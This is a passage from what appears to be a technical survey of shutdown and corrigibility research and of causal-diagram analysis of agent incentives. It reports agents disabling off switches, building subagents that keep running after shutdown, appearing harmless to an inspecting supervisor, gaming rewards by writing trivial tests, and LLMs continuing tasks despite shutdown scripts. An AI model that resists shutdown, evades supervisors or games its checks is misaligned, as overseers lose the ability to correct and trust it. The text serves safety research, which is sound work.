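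They use a two-state example to show how an agent that takes interruptions into account goes wrong. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent there, while action a earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 and takes it back, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns 0. With γ = 0.5, always choosing a from state 1 is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time in state 2, it is worth at most 1.75. Always choosing b in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it.

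The guarantee requires θ to start below 1, so the stop button sometimes fails by design. If every visit to some part of the world ended in an interruption, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is θ = 1 − c′/log t, where c′ is a constant no greater than 1. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows learning in the places where people interrupt the agent. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

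"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends the weaker guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. It leaves open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy, without estimating values, can easily be made safely interruptible. It also leaves open how to handle scheduled interruptions. A robot that is switched off at two o'clock every night should prepare by putting down what it is carrying, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

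### Intended and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this approach. They add one component to a Markov decision process, a rule P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Each step then has three stages:

1. The policy π gives probabilities for the intended action.
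2. The rule P_A turns these into probabilities for the executed action.
3. The environment responds to the executed action.

Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process the two are the same. A simple modification filters out forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A modification can also depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might inspect the agent's neural network and let the agent proceed only if the network looks acceptable.

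An agent could avoid modification in two ways. It could steer towards states where its actions are modified less, by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it could shape its policy so as not to trigger the modification, for example by looking harmless under inspection. Langlois and Everitt call an incentive to do the first an adversarial state incentive, and an incentive to do the second an adversarial policy incentive. Which of them an agent has depends on the equation its learning algorithm solves.

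Reward maximisation is a search for the policy with the highest total reward in practice, treating everything between policy and reward as a black box. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep the better ones, work this way. Modifications affect the reward, so the agent has both incentives.

Q-learning is designed to reach Bellman optimality, where each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications, and the agent has neither incentive.

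Sarsa has two generalisations, which differ in where the next action in the target comes from. Virtual Sarsa takes it from the intended policy and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring modifications. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. It accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive. Its equations sometimes have no solution.

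| What the algorithm solves for | Example | Reason to seek states with less modification | Reason to shape its policy to avoid modification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. It is therefore a counterexample to researchers' earlier suspicion that the important distinction was between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning.

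### A supervisor who runs simulations

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the agent is in reality, the supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If it would, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

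Each algorithm had 100 training runs of ten million steps, and all of its runs ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Initial choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
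| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is persuasive for a test environment, but in deployment an agent that the supervisor has to stop nearly every time would be useless until someone corrected the reward.

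### Interruption and damage

The indifference that makes an agent leave its off switch alone also makes it fail to protect its control over its own actions. Langlois and Everitt showed this with two gridworlds. In one, an agent may be stopped on its way to a goal unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's own 90% of the time. None of the algorithms they tested did the right thing in both, which was to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

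In a further experiment, the agent chooses among three levers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the modification favours whichever levers its policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the lever with reward 1, so the agent mostly pulled the other two and its average reward was −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of the probability on the lever with reward −1, and the average reward was 0.55.

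An algorithm can pass both gridworld tests if the designer chooses which action to record for each modification. Q-learning ignores a modification if its data contain the executed action, but treats the modification as part of the environment if they contain the intended action. After the whisky, the agent would then find that "right" often takes it left, and it would learn to avoid drinking. The designer can therefore record executed actions for the off switch and intended actions for the whisky, which places the off switch's effect inside the agent and the whisky's effect in its environment. The method fails if the modification depends on anything besides the state and the policy's action probabilities there, so it cannot handle the supervisor who runs simulations.

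It also requires someone to know which kind of modification has occurred. Suppose the humanoid on its stepladder commands a leg to move and the leg stays still, either because an operator pressed the stop button or because a motor burned out. If the program records a burned-out motor as an interruption, the robot learns nothing about protecting its motors. If it records the operator's stop as a motor failure, the robot gains a reason to avoid the operator. The boundary therefore has to be drawn according to the cause of each failure, which the robot may not be able to determine from its own sensors.

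### Utility indifference and the building site

The interruptions discussed so far temporarily replace one policy with another. Permanently shutting down an agent that has already set other machines to work also raises the question of whether those machines count as part of the agent.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from an AI that people can blow up at the first sign of defection. The threat is not enough, because the AI can respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. The proposed remedy is to make the AI indifferent to whether the event happens. Soares and colleagues apply the idea to their three-step model of an agent with a shutdown button. They want a utility function that meets five requirements:

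1. The agent shuts down if the button is pressed.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Let U_N be the utility function for the normal goal and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where a₁ is the agent's first action and

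f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. The second cancels the utility it expects from U_S. The expected utility is therefore the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press.

The same cancellation makes the design fail the fourth requirement. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent running a construction project writes software to control the heavy machinery. The agent can include a function that safely stops the machines when the button is pressed. Suppose writing this function reduces the normal utility from 10 to 9.9, and U_S is 0 if everything stops but −1,000 if the machines keep running.

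| | With stop function | Without stop function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal utility, button not pressed | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility, button pressed | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Total, button pressed | 9.9 | 10 |

The correction compensates the agent for the entire penalty, so the agent leaves the function out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent gains by omitting it and however large the penalty. When the button is pressed, the agent still shuts down, but the machines keep running. The failure does not come from drawing the boundary too narrowly, because Soares and colleagues let U_S depend on what the agent has built as well as on whether the original hardware stops. They add that Armstrong's version avoids this problem, though it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs.

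The third requirement also fails if the agent can build another machine. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the agent receives the same amount if the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. A rule against the agent pressing its own button would help only if it also covered the arm.

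Under causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent's preparations for shutdown count toward its score. The agent chooses a policy that scores well on the sum of its normal utility if an intervention leaves the button unpressed and its shutdown utility if an intervention presses it, with no correction term. In the building-site example, the sum is 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 with the stop function and 10 − 1,000 = −990 without it, so the agent writes the function. Because interventions set both cases, the agent still gains nothing by influencing the programmers' choice.

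*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) returns to the fourth requirement and notes that the 2015 designs provably fail it. It also warns that an agent that learns by accepting changes to its goal can acquire an incentive to manipulate people into making dangerous changes.

None of this defines shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it has half-finished a building when the button is pressed. Abandoning the machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Taking down what it has built would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. The designer also can't make it an absolute requirement that everything be stoppable, because the agent might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

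### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put the question of what has to stop into a single variable. They model shutdown as a causal influence diagram, which Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls a shutdown game. It contains a chain of five variables:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

In Carey and Everitt's model, D₁ is what the AI system does first, H is the person's instruction, D₂ is the system's response, S is whether the system has shut down, and U is the person's utility. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that shutdown has happened. They define S as covering the system "and any subagents". They separate S from D₂ because a system may decide to obey but be unable to if it has already built subagents that do not take orders.

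Their guarantee has three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If someone sets H to 0 by intervention, S is certain to be 0.
- **Vigilance.** The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse for them than shutting down.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. A vigilant person asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system stops. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which caution requires to be at least neutral. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

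The proof works whatever S stands for, so this guarantee depends unusually little on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Suppose an assistant has started a helper that will not stop on request. The user's utility would be 0 if both stopped, and 5 lower if the helper kept running after the assistant shut down.

| What S covers | Obedience | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant and helper | Fails, because the helper keeps running | Holds, because utility is 0 if both stop |
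| Assistant only | Holds | Fails, because utility is −5 with the helper running |

The assistant does not qualify whether or not the helper counts as part of it, though a different condition fails in each case. If the helper were worth 5 to the user instead, the assistant could qualify under the narrow definition but not the broad one. The guarantee would still be true, because it concerns the user's utility, which includes the effects of everything the assistant has started.

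A second result from Carey and Everitt does depend on the boundary. They call a policy non-obstructive if it would do at least as well as shutdown even if the person's values and instructions changed. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the changes do not make the person less vigilant. But if S covers only the assistant, the helper also runs in the world used for comparison. A user who came to hate the helper would have no way to stop it, and the test would not detect this.

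The first result is robust, but it requires the person's true utility function, which appears in the definitions of both vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had this function could simply tell the system to maximise it. For caution, they suggest approximations such as attainable utility preservation, but an agent may be able to evade that kind of penalty by building an independent helper. Vigilance also does not rule out manipulation, since a system might cure cancer while talking the user into giving it more computing power.

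In the same framework, utility indifference works only if the system will be able to obey regardless of its earlier actions, so it assumes that the system has built nothing unstoppable. Causal indifference requires only that some policy preserve the ability to obey, and it gives the system a reason to choose such a policy. Both remove the system's instrumental control incentive on the instruction, but neither gives it a reason to keep the person properly informed.

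Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though not the person's utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has outsourced its work could be ineffective. They suggest that, ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. They leave open how to define this, and therefore which machines belong in S.

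### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing the motive for resisting shutdown by giving agents incomplete preferences. A trajectory is everything that an agent does and encounters until it is shut down. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, an agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both are the same length. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so in practice it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect the probability of being shut down at any moment. It therefore will not give up anything to avoid shutdown, even if its goals are bad.

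*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in 2026. The agents collected coins in gridworlds where a button could lengthen the game. The researchers measured neutrality as the entropy of the game's length, which is highest when every possible length is equally likely. They measured usefulness as the number of coins collected, divided by the most that could be collected in a game of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

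An agent can be perfectly useful in this sense and still miss a large reward. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet its usefulness is perfect because it does as well as possible in each length of game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that adding coins that can be reached only in the longer game makes the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues also recognised that this definition of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. How much the loss matters depends on how often an agent does more good by running longer, which gridworlds cannot show.

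A separate objection concerns subagents. A trajectory's length is the time until the agent is shut down, so it depends on what counts as part of the agent. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might be shut down after five steps in each of two trajectories. In one, it has built a machine that goes on making paperclips for another 45 steps, and in the other it has built nothing. Both trajectories are five steps long, so POST allows a preference between them, and the agent prefers to build the machine. If the machine counts as part of the agent, the first trajectory is 50 steps long and the second is still five, so POST rules out that preference.

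Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that can be shut down, but makes two points in reply. First, an exact copy of a model is as easy to make as a copy of a list of numbers, and it would also be neutral about its own shutdown. To make a capable subagent that was not neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face the problem of getting the new system to do what it wanted. People could also watch for the creation of such subagents more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. Second, a POST-agent will not give up anything to make it more likely that shutdown comes later, so it will not give up anything to hide what it is building.

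These replies are strongest for subagents as capable as the original. They are weaker for the software on the building site, which can keep running without training or a wish to survive, as long as it lacks a stop function. Exact copies raise a subtler problem, because the definition makes each copy neutral about the length of its own trajectory but not about the length of another copy's. Among trajectories in which copy A is shut down at a given time, A may prefer those in which copy B keeps working, so it may have a reason to protect B. Counting all the copies as one agent would remove that reason, but someone would then have to define the length of a trajectory in which the copies stop at different times.

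Other recent work mostly leaves out subagents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents shutdown as a single binary variable attached to each act, and requires the agent's preferences about the rest of the act to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. The paper's three requirements for a safe agent concern turning the agent off, leaving the shutdown mechanism alone and otherwise working effectively. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explicitly sets aside how to preserve shutdown as a system evolves.

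### Making every new agent inherit the rules

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes subagents in its model. The agent can take a spawn action, which starts a new process with a specified policy. The state of the world includes a list of all running subagents. An agent counts as corrigible only if everything it spawns meets the same safety conditions at all later times.

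The agent has five separate utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety violation. Nayebi proves that if the utilities are exact and there is only one round of play, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

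A further theorem covers many rounds, spawning and imperfectly learned utilities. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound is an error term multiplied by two factors, one of which is

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

for T rounds. The theorem also assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2B · γ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total utility available in one round. The smallest weight among the four safety utilities caps one of these margins, and B is more than four times that weight. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent cares very little about anything beyond the next step. With γ = 0.1, the factor above is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds. Unless the errors are minute, the bound says nothing.

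The theorem assumes that every spawned process inherits the five utilities unchanged. This defines a subagent in advance as anything created through the spawn action. But the agent may also be able to write files, and a program that it wrote and someone else later ran would not have gone through spawn. The model also assumes that choosing "off" puts the whole game into a permanent shutdown state, so the hard case on the building site, where a helper outlives its parent, cannot occur.

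Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker alters a descendant. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually halts, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An overseer can still verify a particular agent designed to be checked, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible for any agent. But the overseer cannot let agents build whatever they like and rely on a universal test afterwards.

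The proposals therefore reach different distances beyond the system whose button is pressed.

| Proposal | What its guarantee covers | What falls outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe interruptibility and modified actions | The one policy being learned | Copies and subagents, which the models do not include |
| Utility indifference | The agent itself | Successors, which it will pay nothing to keep stoppable |
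| Causal indifference | The agent and any machine whose running lowers its shutdown utility | Machines that the shutdown utility overlooks |
| Shutdown games | Everything included in S, by definition the system and its subagents | Control over anything the modeller has not recognised as a subagent |
| POST-agency | The agent, and each exact copy with regard to its own shutdown | Other machines, and one copy's efforts to protect another |
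| Nayebi's five utilities | The agent and whatever it spawns with the same utilities | Altered descendants and programs started in other ways |

### Tests on language models

Experiments with language models have so far concentrated on the first of these cases, a single running system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

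Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the resistance to shutdown in the three models they tested. Explaining that a model could shut down by continuing to ask for the next problem was enough, and so was explaining that it was being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable model. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from models trying to finish their task. The study measured whether a model kept answering problems, so it could not show whether the model would have left a copy or a helper running.

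## How does the choice of variables affect what a causal diagram says an agent wants to control?

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing it is a way to raise the agent's utility. For causal influence diagrams with one decision, D, Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can have such an incentive on a variable X if and only if a path leads from D through X to a utility variable U:

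D → … → X → … → U

An analyst can apply this test before anyone has built the system. But whoever draws the graph chooses which variables to include and how to divide them up.

### The path criterion

The formal definition compares two expected utilities. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes. U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision affected everything else as usual.

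In an invented example, the system that recommends posts fills a user's feed each day with either calm or angry posts. Calm posts leave the user's opinions moderate, and angry posts make them extreme. The share of posts the user clicks depends on both the posts and the user's opinions.

| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm posts | 40% | 20% |
| Angry posts | 30% | 60% |

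If the system's utility is clicks, its best choice is angry posts, which get a 60% click rate. If the user read the angry posts but kept the opinions that calm posts would have left, the click rate would be 30%. Because the two rates differ, the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. The graph also indicates this incentive, because it contains the path posts → opinions → clicks.

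The system has no instrumental control incentive over the user's original opinions. It would gain if it could set them, but no post can change what the user thought beforehand, so no arrow leads to them from the decision.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, meaning that some set of numbers consistent with the graph would produce one. Without a path, no incentive is possible, so safety arguments tend to rely on missing paths. Even a correct verdict of "no incentive" does not rule out side effects, and Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" that covers both incentivized influence and side effects.

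The criterion assumes that the arrows are causal, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it makes a single decision. If the agent will act again later, the modeller can fix a policy for the later decisions and treat them as chance variables, which makes them part of the agent's environment.

Leaving out a variable can hide an incentive completely. If the recommender's diagram omits opinions, its only arrow runs from posts to clicks. The system still picks angry posts, because they score 60% on clicks and calm posts score 40%, but the analyst can't use the diagram to check for an incentive to influence opinions.

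### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that acts only once. The actor's action A leads to a state S, which determines a reward R. The critic supplies Q, a list with an estimated reward for each action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when its estimate matches the reward.

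Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. Action 0 leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. The critic learns these estimates, so the actor takes action 1. If an engineer swaps the two probabilities and retrains the program, the actor takes action 0. The program as a whole steers towards the rewarding state, although neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility.

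There are three ways to draw this program:

| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Relevant paths | Incentive on state and reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | A for the actor, Q for the critic | Y for the actor, W for the critic | A → S → R → W ends in the critic's utility, not the actor's | None for either agent, if one applies the single-agent test to each in turn |
| Critic only | Q | W | Q → Y → W misses S and R | None |
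| One combined agent | A | R | A → S → R | Both |

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the critic-only diagram in 2019 to question whether incentive analysis was reliable. The diagram looks reasonable, but it gives a plainly wrong answer about a program that steers towards reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is a modelling mistake, because the actor is an agent too. They regard the two-agent diagram as correct but say the single-agent test does not apply to it. They also accept the combined diagram as an accurate but less detailed description of the same program.

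They gave no argument for accepting it, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. In the two-agent model, the critic works out the expected reward of each action and the actor picks the action with the higher estimate. In the combined model, a single agent picks the action with the higher expected reward. Both models give the same action whatever the probabilities that link actions to states and states to rewards. The two models therefore make the same predictions about actions, states and rewards however someone changes the world around the program.

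This justifies the combined diagram for questions about the state and the reward. The combined diagram omits the critic, so an analyst still needs the two-agent version for questions about the critic, such as what would happen if someone corrupted its estimates.

### A recommender and its model of the user

Everitt and colleagues suggested removing the recommender's incentive by changing its utility. The system would maximise predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions to calculate them. In the new diagram, posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility, so the system has no incentive to influence them.

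Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how engineers obtained the predictor. Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that the engineers fitted it to records of what moderate users clicked while reading a whole day's feed. Angry feeds made those users more extreme as they read, so the predictor gives 60% for angry posts and 40% for calm ones. The system then chooses angry posts, as it did when its utility was real clicks.

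Now suppose the engineers fitted the predictor to clicks on posts they had offered one at a time to users whose opinions had not shifted. It predicts a 30% chance of a click for angry posts and 40% for calm ones, so the system chooses calm posts. The diagram is the same in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues recognized this danger and wrote that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click, without including the effect of changed opinions. They proposed training it on posts offered individually. But the graphical test uses only their diagram, which doesn't include this requirement.

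The test's result is still correct under its own definition. If something stopped this user's opinions from changing, the predicted clicks would stay at 60%, so the system gains nothing from that change. It chooses angry posts because they changed the opinions of earlier users. If those users had reacted differently, the predictor would have been different, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues count this dependence as goal-directed influence on people. Their reading seems more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the system, because the user ends up with the same feed and the same extreme opinions under either reading.

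### When the diagram is reliable

Kenton and colleagues also defend graphical analysis. They give every variable in the diagram a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which that variable responds to its causes. They say an analyst can trust the diagram if no mechanisms except those of decisions respond to other mechanisms.

The recommender fails this condition when its predictor is built from records of whole feeds, because the rule that turns posts into predicted clicks then depends on how posts change people's opinions. The critic-only diagram also fails it, because it treats the actor's choice as a chance variable even though the actor's rule for choosing changes whenever the critic's estimates do.

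Physical processes often meet the condition easily. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, however high the country is. Researchers in causal machine learning routinely assume that mechanisms are independent in this sense. Kenton and colleagues warn that the assumption fails for agents' decision rules, and they give sociological data and the data that reinforcement learners generate during training as likely examples.

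This is a serious restriction for AI safety, where the interesting diagrams usually contain people or trained components. A click predictor, a learned reward model and an overseer who learns from experience all follow rules that depend on how the rest of the system behaves. The analyst could satisfy the condition by relabelling each of these as a decision, but the diagram would then have several decisions and probably several agents, so the single-decision test would no longer apply, as happened with the actor and the critic.

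Designers can sometimes meet the condition by controlling where a learned component gets its information. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for training agents that work in several steps. At each step, training rewards the agent only for the immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Using the path criterion, they show that the agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and overseer approval, but not later states and rewards, so each step in effect has its own agent.

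In one of their tests, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and the new method did not. The overseer must not base approval on how the agent's actions turned out, because when it did, the agent could again learn to cheat over several steps. If an overseer had learned what to approve from the outcomes of earlier runs, the diagram of a single run would not show this, just as the recommender's diagram did not show where its predictor came from.

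### Removing the incentive along chosen paths

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a state that the designer has split into two parts. The delicate part contains things that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. Everything else is robust. The agent then maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. The score of an action a is

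E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the value that the delicate state Z would have had under a default action ā. The agent's choice cannot change Z_ā, so there is no path from the decision through the delicate state to the utility.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If the designer designates the person's position as delicate and computes the score as though the person stayed put, the agent takes the long route and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Unlike an agent with an impact penalty, this agent has no incentive to change the person's position or to preserve it.

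The default action raises the same problem as the no-op in an impact penalty. Suppose the user's opinions are delicate in the recommender example. If the default is calm posts, the score uses moderate opinions, so calm posts get 40%, angry posts get 30%, and the system chooses calm posts. If the default is angry posts, the score uses extreme opinions, so calm posts get 20%, angry posts get 60%, and the system chooses angry posts. The system has no incentive to influence the user's opinions in either case.

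Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing the default by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, or freezing that state at its present value. They note that rewarding clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's preferences amounts to freezing the state. Freezing requires no default action, but it suits only things that change little.

All three depend on the delicate state being a separate variable. Suppose angry posts get more clicks because they put the user in a bad mood, and extreme opinions don't affect clicks. If the designer has marked only opinions as delicate, the path posts → mood → clicks remains, and angry posts still score 60%. If the model instead had one variable for the user's whole state of mind, marking it as delicate would also remove the incentive to leave users satisfied.

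Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality", and that deciding what is delicate is partly an ethical question. In their simulated recommender, they treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the service, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good recommendations. A designer worried about compulsive use might disagree. The designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone cannot measure these path-specific effects over more than one time step.

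An agent with no incentive to influence a state may still influence it. In the simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article, all three defaults slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet.

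They know of no general way to prove stability. They connect the problem to an argument in Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* that an agent may systematically influence a variable, without any incentive to do so, if that variable carries information about the agent's utility. For example, the posts that a user finds most interesting might happen to be the ones that would radicalise them.

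*Path-Specific Objectives* leaves the choice of variables to a designer. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent makes that choice itself when it draws a causal influence diagram of its task, which it consults before acting and revises as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, which is an advantage. But if a recommender left opinions out of its diagram, it could not use the diagram to identify the risk of angry posts.

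### Several agents in one diagram

The single-decision test is hardest to apply when other agents strongly affect the outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that causal models of an agent's behaviour assume that other agents' decisions do not affect its utility, which is rarely true outside the laboratory. Causal diagrams can include several agents, but predicting behaviour from them requires a further assumption about how the agents respond to one another. Analysts usually assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

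*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such diagrams to create incentives, and tries to steer a group by changing just one member. The designer gives that agent extra information before it decides and an extra reward for an outcome the designer wants. In the diagram, the extra reward adds an arrow from the desired outcome to that agent's utility.

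Detecting an incentive that several agents share is harder. Kenton and colleagues wrote that the actor-critic program required a new concept to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. Jørgensen and colleagues instead ask when a group behaves enough like one agent for a single-agent diagram to describe it. They require the simpler model to predict what the group does, including after someone changes the circumstances.

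They tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels from a model that treated each country as one agent. They then compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that ignored the change.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model, relative to the baseline |
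| --- | --- |
| Payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully | 95% lower |
| The median vote wins | 89% lower |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 9% higher |

So whether an analyst can treat a country as an agent depends on how it votes. The simulation is a proof of concept with simple, invented preferences, and real electorates would be much harder to model.

Two agents with the same goal can't always be modelled as a single agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The combined model rules out that outcome, so it is not a valid description of the pair.

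If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the combined model becomes valid, even though the payoffs and available actions are the same as before. An analyst therefore has to know how the agents reason about each other before merging them. If the pair can get stuck at 0 and 0, no single-agent diagram is available, and the analyst cannot use the path criterion to find what the two agents jointly have reason to control.

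## Can experiments reveal which part of a system is the agent?

The path criterion applies only after someone has labelled a variable as a decision. Kenton and colleagues set out to find these labels by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

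### Changing the rules

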